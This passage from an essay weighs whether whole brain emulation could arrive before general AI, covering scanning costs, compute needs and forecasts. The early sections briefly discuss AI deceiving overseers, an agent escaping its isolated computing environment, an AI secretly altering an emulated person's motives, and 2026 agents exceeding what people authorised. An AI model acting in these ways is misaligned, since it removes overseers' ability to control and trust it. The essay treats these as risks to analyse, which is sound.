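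Restricting what the assistant can do is more promising, and it would slow neuroscience proportionally less than AI research because neuroscience experiments take longer. If a team spent a week checking each of the AI's plans, it would lengthen a three-month round of experiments on neurons by about 8% and a one-month round by about 23%. In AI research, a week's delay for each check would cancel most of the benefit. When GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, they tested nearly 30,000 recipes in only six rounds, so people could have reviewed every round without approving every recipe.

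The team would still have to recognise a bad plan. Hubinger discusses one method, debate, in which a model argues for an answer to a human judge and a copy of the model tries to win by exposing the answer's flaws. The two models can also inspect each other's internal workings for signs of deception. Hubinger considers it very much an open question whether honest answers would usually win. Training the models to catch deception is also difficult, because it seems to require examples of deceptive models, which nobody wants to create.

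Limits on access may also come too late. In another of the proposals, developers train a powerful agent only to help teach a second model, then discard it. Hubinger warns that the agent could break out of its isolated computing environment before being discarded. An emulation assistant could likewise be dangerous during training, before anyone gives it a task.

The most serious problem with the idea is that even perfect restrictions would apply only to the emulation project's own AI. If one company can build an AI good enough to save decades of neuroscience research, its competitors probably can too, and some of them will use theirs to improve AI with far fewer checks. A well-run laboratory could make its own assistant reasonably safe and still lose the race to companies that let theirs act without waiting for permission.

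### An aligned AI that builds the emulation

The third reply is to accept that the AI will be powerful and try to make it trustworthy. Davidad remarked in 2023 that a friendly superintelligence would accelerate all of emulation research, and that many people think it should. *Scanless Whole Brain Emulation* considers a milder version, in which human-level AI that thinks many times faster than people builds the emulation during a short pause on superhuman AI, but calls this "a far shot".

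One objection is that people who can trust such an AI have already solved most of the problem they wanted emulations for. A commenter on *Does davidad’s uploading moonshot work?* asked why producing faster safety researchers should be any easier than aligning AI. The commenter thought that a community of such researchers could probably find out how to align AI if they had a hundred years, so an AI that reliably produced this community would have almost solved alignment. Another commenter guessed that after a hundred years the researchers would choose a plausible solution that didn't work.

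This reasoning shows how valuable the emulations would be, but not that the AI must be fully trustworthy before it starts. An emulation might be easier to check than a new theory of AI safety, because people can compare its parts with living neurons and its memories with the person's diary. People could then get useful work from an AI they only partly trusted, much as a company can from a contractor whose work it inspects.

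But the most important traits would be the hardest to check. A team can test in an afternoon whether an emulation remembers a childhood holiday, but it would need years to test whether the emulation stays honest. Brain models built with machine learning can also reach similar scores with different values for their unknown parameters, as Lappalainen and colleagues' fly models did. An AI trying to alter a person's motives slightly might be able to hide the change in such parameters.

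The order of events would also be worse than the one Bostrom discussed. *Superintelligence 27* explains that if emulations came first, a second transition, to engineered AI, might follow. This second transition would probably be less explosive because the emulations would already be fast and numerous, and they might find the new AI easier to control because they would be closer to it in ability. If a powerful AI has to build the emulations, people would face the first powerful AI without the emulations' help. One reason to build emulations, though not to rely on them, is that they could still help control later, stronger systems.

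### What happened in 2026

In 2026 general-purpose models reached the thresholds that their developers had set for dangerous cyber ability, and AI agents went beyond what people had authorised. Human brain emulation was still not close. The memo names BAAIWorm, a model of *C. elegans* that reproduces basic movements, as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism. Its synapses don't change, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

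General-purpose models, then, became dangerous well before they were much use for emulation. One plausible reason is that models can practise attacking computer systems over and over, since an attack happens entirely in software and the attacker usually finds out quickly whether it worked. Research on a living brain offers far less practice, because each result takes weeks and may be hard to interpret.

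This is strong evidence for the second premise. Models became dangerous in at least one way before they could do a neuroscientist's job, so an AI that could save decades of neuroscience would probably be far beyond the same thresholds. But crossing a threshold means only that a model could help someone do harm, and each developer sets its own thresholds. The order is also partly due to companies spending heavily on models that write code, while hardly anyone tried to train a model to diagnose a faulty brain emulation.

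The agents' behaviour counts more strongly against the idea of a restricted assistant. That plan depends on an AI staying within the limits people set, and in 2026 some agents didn't, even though they were less capable than the assistant would have to be. Better controls might have stopped them. A careful laboratory running slow experiments would also have more time to notice a problem than a company running thousands of agents at once. But anyone proposing such an assistant now has to explain why its limits would hold when others failed.

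None of this is much evidence about narrow tools. A network that traces neurons has no access to other computers and no way to plan an attack, and better tracing doesn't give it either. General ability also wasn't the best route to good tracing in 2026. In Li and colleagues' proofreading tests, small models trained for the job easily beat the leading commercial ones.

The record doesn't show that narrow tools are enough, either. By 2026 they had made brain maps far cheaper but hadn't produced any animal emulation that learns as the original would. The worm would be a good test because its wiring map is already complete, so better tracing can't account for much of any further progress. The first premise would look much weaker if a team used only narrow tools and human judgement to build a worm emulation that learned and forgot like a particular living worm. It would look stronger if the team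 succeeded only after handing the research to a general-purpose AI, and people could then see how capable that AI had to be.

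## The 2026 estimate that emulation comes only after superhuman AI

The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that general AI will probably come first, then superhuman AI, and then human brain emulation, at least about a year after general AI. If researchers need general AI to finish emulating even a worm, they will have it long before anyone scans a human brain. PulseAugur's *Whole brain emulation unlikely to aid AI transition, study finds* lists the author as djbinder, a user of the forum LessWrong. Djbinder used Claude extensively for the writing and calculations, and credits the appendices to it. The numbers are rough, but the memo includes most of the working, so readers can check them.

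### Scanning a human brain

djbinder bases the electron microscopy estimate on a mouse brain, writing that 20 machines took about four years to image one, or 80 scope-years. Nobody has done this, so the figure must be a projection. A mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷ voxels at a resolution of 10 nanometres, and a machine that captured 200 million voxels a second would need about 80 years to image it. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger, which gives the memo's figure of 190,000 scope-years. But 200 million voxels a second is the top of the memo's range for these machines, and the total would double at the bottom of the range, 100 million.

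The estimate for expansion microscopy starts from an experiment in which LICONN's developers imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue in 6.5 hours. At that speed, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year and take 900,000 years to image a human brain. Some light-sheet microscopes capture voxels 56 times faster, but not yet sharply enough to trace neurons. If someone could combine their speed with LICONN's tissue preparation, one microscope would need 16,000 years.

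That last figure is optimistic. The fastest microscope in the 2024 comparison by Collins, Huffman and Koene would need 373,000 years, about 23 times as long. They assumed 24-fold expansion, which explains part of the difference, since tissue expanded 16-fold would take up less than a third as much space. Most of the rest comes from different assumptions about speed.

At $250,000 each, 16,000 microscopes would cost $4 billion and could finish one round of imaging in a year. Electron microscopes would cost roughly $100 billion. Showing 20 kinds of molecule would take about four rounds, or 64,000 microscope-years.

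Djbinder doubts that even a superhuman AI could find a fundamentally better way to scan. Describing every synapse would take only about two petabytes, at 100 bits for each of 170 trillion synapses. But the information is spread through 1,200 cubic centimetres of tissue in details as small as 15 nanometres, so a microscope has to collect about 500,000 times as much raw data. No known signal could carry that much information out of a living brain without damaging it. This is a good reason to expect scanning to remain a large physical job, though djbinder admits not having looked very hard for alternatives.

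### Why emulation would take at least another year

The memo assumes that if general AI arrived tomorrow and quickly became superhuman, tracing neurons and correcting the errors would cost almost nothing, and AI would design excellent experiments. Three slow steps would remain.

| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the update rules | 3–12 months | each batch of neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
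| Scanning and emulating a mouse | 2–4 months | every failed attempt costs weeks or months |
| Scanning a human brain | 2–4 months | chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The project would have to do these steps mostly in order. An emulated mouse can't be a fair test until its update rules are roughly right, and nobody should destroy a human brain before the method has worked on a mouse. The times in the table total 7 to 20 months. Djbinder gives about six months as the very optimistic minimum and thinks more than 12 months is realistic.

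The short end of the range requires nearly everything to work the first time. Good molecular simulations would have to replace most of the experiments on neurons, leaving one batch of experiments to derive the rules and another to check them. Factories would also have to start making microscopes before the mouse test had shown what resolution and which stains a human scan needed. A three-month scan would need about 64,000 microscopes, for a total of $16 billion if each still cost $250,000.

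Checking the result could easily take longer than the memo allows. A team would have to run an emulated mouse for several weeks, even at five times normal speed, to find out whether it still learns normally after three months of experience. Djbinder notes that a cautious team might also want to emulate a monkey before scanning a person.

The estimate also counts time from the arrival of general AI, but relies on superhuman AI to do the intellectual work. If AI stayed near human level for several years, finding the update rules would probably take much longer. But the delay would matter less, because emulated researchers would have less catching up to do.

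### Whether early money would be wasted

Djbinder estimates that $100 million spent on emulation before general AI would bring the first human emulation forward by about 0.3 months, or nine days. To get this figure, Djbinder multiplies the estimated number of months that all the field's early work would save by the share of that work the $100 million would pay for.

| General AI arrives in | Field's spending by then | Time saved by the whole field | Share due to the $100 million | Time saved by the $100 million |
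|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $100 million | 0.5 months | 50% | 0.25 months |
| 5 years | $250 million | 1 month | 30% | 0.3 months |
| 10 years | $600 million | 2 months | 15% | 0.3 months |
| 20 years | $3 billion | 3 months | 3% | 0.1 months |

The last column changes little because a longer wait lets the field achieve more but makes any one donation a smaller part of the total. The answer therefore depends mostly on the numbers in the third column, which the memo doesn't derive. If the field's work over five years saved six months instead of one, $100 million would save 1.8 months.

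Djbinder's main reason for keeping the third column low is that modelling, especially finding the update rules, will be the bottleneck and can't be done in advance without AI that is nearly general. But much of the modelling time goes to growing neurons, which AI can't speed up. By the memo's estimate, a laboratory could make a million measurements of neurons for about $100 million. If it made the right ones before general AI arrived, a superhuman AI could start from that data and might need only one new batch to check its rules. That would save one to three months, about three to ten times the saving the memo allows for.

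This works only if the laboratory chooses the right neurons and stains, and djbinder thinks much early data would prove useless. A mouse connectome made before anyone knows which molecules matter could easily leave out an important one. A superhuman AI would also replace most early software and theories.

However, measurements tend to stay useful longer than the methods used to analyse them. AlphaFold was trained on protein structures that biologists had been depositing since the 1970s, long before anyone could have designed such a system. Brain images would likewise remain useful if AI later replaced the software that traced them. The memo's claim that most early analysis would be redone is probably right, but its view of well-chosen experiments seems too pessimistic.

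Djbinder expects general AI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. If it takes 20, the table's estimate of three months saved is reasonable only if funding stays low. The table assumes the field will spend $3 billion. With tens of billions, Schons considers a human emulation possible in the late 2040s, shortly after general AI would arrive around 2046. Researchers that close to an emulation would surely have saved more than three months of later work. If general AI arrives in under five years, djbinder expects almost no benefit, because new laboratories would still be hiring and training people.

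Even if $100 million brought emulation forward by three months, the memo's dates would still put emulation after general AI. Early spending at this scale could shorten the gap, but it is very unlikely to make emulation come first.

### Twenty thousand chips for one mind

An emulation would also have to be affordable to run. The memo's example is a model with 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated 10,000 times a second. Updating every synapse each time would take 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations a second, which would require about 200,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. Moving the data in and out of memory would raise this to between 400,000 and a million chips.

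Most of that work would be unnecessary. Neurons in the cortex typically fire one to five times a second, so more than 99.9% of the updates would change nothing. A program could update each synapse only when a spike reaches it. The main limit would then be the memory needed to store the state of every synapse:

number of chips = synapse data / memory per chip

Storing the synapses as lower-precision numbers would take about 3.5 petabytes. Each chip holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 40,000 chips. Djbinder's central estimate of 20,000 also assumes that engineers can delete many of the weakest synapses, leaving about two petabytes. Nobody has tested whether a detailed brain simulation would still work after that, and the deletion could erase any memories stored in those synapses.

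Asimov Press also published a figure of 20,000 chips for a human brain in Schons's essay, but that figure is for much simpler simulated neurons, so the two estimates don't confirm each other.

Renting 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $40,000 an hour. The emulation could run up to about five times as fast as a person. At that speed, the chips would have 20 microseconds for each step, and calculating what the neurons do would take about 11 microseconds. At ten times human speed, the chips would have only 10 microseconds for each step, so they couldn't finish the calculations in time.

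An hour of emulated thought would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the $200 an hour that djbinder assumes for a senior human professional. The same chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Djbinder cites a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. One percent of that capacity could run only 50 emulations.

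This argument rules out the plan of running thousands of trusted, emulated researchers. It's less decisive against using a few emulations for jobs that need a particular person. Running ten continuously for a year would cost about $3.5 billion, which a government or large AI company could afford if it thought the emulations would prevent a disaster.

But the emulations would have to do something that living people with AI assistants couldn't. Djbinder doubts they would, and also expects engineers to understand and test AI systems better than emulations. That expectation seems less reassuring after 2026, when AI agents repeatedly did things people hadn't authorised, but an untested mind made from a flawed brain scan might be no safer.

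If the cost of memory fell tenfold, the cost of emulated thought would fall to 4 to 20 times that of a human professional's time. AI models would also get cheaper to run, so emulations would probably remain uncompetitive for ordinary work.

A team could also train a smaller network to imitate the emulation. Djbinder thinks this might work for the next few seconds of behaviour, but is much less confident that it would work for changes in a person's beliefs over months. To learn those changes, the network might need examples from an emulation that had lived through those months, which would be expensive and possibly cruel. The smaller network would only imitate the person, which weakens the reason for trusting it.

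### Other forecasts for emulation

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated the date statistically. He assumed that emulation would arrive once computers, scanning and neuroscience were all ready:

emulation date = latest of (computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date)

He drew the three dates at random from ranges he considered plausible and repeated this 100,000 times. In the model, emulation has a 50% chance of arriving before 2064 and a 2.4% chance of arriving before 2040, if it is possible at all.

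Computing was the last to be ready in 56% of the runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. But these shares are sensitive to the data on computing costs. When Sandberg used an older set, neuroscience came last in 51% of the runs and the halfway date moved to 2059. *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, a response to an earlier version, objected that the model assumed computing costs would soon stop falling. Sandberg then added a version in which they keep falling, and wrote that such changes don't alter his conclusions drastically.

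If djbinder is right that 20,000 existing chips would be enough, computing probably won't limit emulation. Sandberg pointed out that emulation's arrival is harder to predict when neuroscience is the limit instead, because the field might seem stuck for years before a sudden breakthrough. If computing were the limit, people could watch emulations of small animals succeed first and estimate when machines would be large enough for a human. Sandberg's point about predictability is probably more useful than the 2064 date, because the model's ranges were his own guesses.

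In his essay for Asimov Press, Schons expects an accurate emulation of a small brain, such as a fly's or a larval zebrafish's, within three to eight years if somebody invests about $100 million. If that works, he estimates that a mouse emulation would cost around $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s, though it could cost ten times as much and take ten years longer. His estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation depends on falling prices, because he calculates that the first human wiring map alone would cost about $100 billion at current prices.

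Eon Systems is far more ambitious. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that the company plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Gizmodo's *Could This AI Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading* contrasted this with a nine-year project that had mapped only part of a mouse's visual system. Two years leaves little time to map all the wiring of a mouse brain and build a model from it. But Eon could claim success with a mouse by the standard it applied to its fly and still be far from what Schons has in mind.

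| Forecast by | Made in | Brain | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg | 2014 | human | 50% chance before 2064, if possible at all |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | 2026 | fly or zebrafish larva | within 3–8 years |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | 2026 | mouse | 2030s, or up to ten years later |
| Schons, for Asimov Press | 2026 | generic human | late 2040s, or 20–50 years later |
| Eon Systems | 2026 | mouse | within two years |
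| Djbinder | 2026 | human | at least about a year after general AI |

Although Djbinder's forecast puts human emulation after general AI, it could still imply the earliest emulation date in the table. If general AI arrived between 2031 and 2036, a determined project might finish in the 2030s, well before Schons's date.

Forecasts for general AI made in 2026 range from the next few years to the middle of the century. If general AI arrives in the 2030s, emulation comes second or is very unlikely to come first under all the human forecasts in the table. If it arrives around 2050, emulation could come first on Schons's most optimistic schedule, but would still come much later if his extra decades are needed.

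### Emulation as a hedge

Some advocates therefore see emulation as insurance against slow AI progress. *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (Koene, 2024) starts from an argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about ten-billion-fold this decade. After that, he argued, spending could hardly rise further, and the easiest improvements in chips would already have been made. If general AI hadn't arrived by then, it might be a long way off.

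Koene argues that AI developers would then need new ideas, and that the brain might be the best place to find them. He recommends emulation over ordinary neuroscience because it would show how brain regions work together, and because a scan of a particular brain lets researchers follow a thought through the actual circuit.

Koene wants emulation funded as a hedge, meant to help people build general AI if the current methods fail. That is almost exactly what critics of emulation fear. Someone who wants emulation to arrive first for safety reasons needs AI to stall and brain research not to restart it.

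A safety hedge would also need the stall to last a long time. General AI would have to stay out of reach until about 2048 on Schons's optimistic dates, or until between 2068 and 2098 with his longer delays. By October 2026 there was little sign of a stall, although Aschenbrenner's argument doesn't predict one until the early 2030s. The memo's table stops at 20 years, so it leaves out any value early funding might have if general AI took much longer. Deliberately halting AI development would also change the calculation by giving emulation more time to catch up.

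Much larger funding could bring emulation forward without a stall in AI progress, but the field couldn't spend it quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people in the field, so even $1 billion would come to more than $2 million per person.

Schons wants to start by spending the $100 million needed to emulate a small brain. The money would pay for a production line that records and then scans many insect or fish brains, covering learning and non-neuronal cells as well. He also suggests eventually building a "Brain Fab", a single facility for human emulation with its own microscopes, animals and computers. Success with a fish would show which measurements an emulation needs, which could spare a later project some failed attempts on mice. The memo's estimate of 0.3 months seems to include little of that benefit.

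Some useful preparation needs very little AI or money, but does need people's consent. Schons lists the ethics of using human brain tissue among the field's constraints. A superhuman AI might quickly design a better stain, but it couldn't give permission on behalf of a donor who had already died. Medical institutions could start asking donors now whether they would accept a scan, an emulation or several copies. They could also record willing donors' memories and abilities over many years, so that a team could compare an emulation with those records. No later technology can supply these answers and records if nobody collects them while the donors are alive.

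Researchers could also agree on tests for what counts as an upload before anyone has a human emulation to promote. The argument over Eon's fly was partly about this definition, and a company with billions of dollars at stake would have a strong incentive to choose an easy one. None of this work would make emulation arrive before general AI, and institutions might be able to do some of it quickly in an emergency. But it is cheap, and even on the memo's pessimistic figures a small programme is much better value than a large one, since djbinder estimates that $10 million would save half as much time as $100 million.
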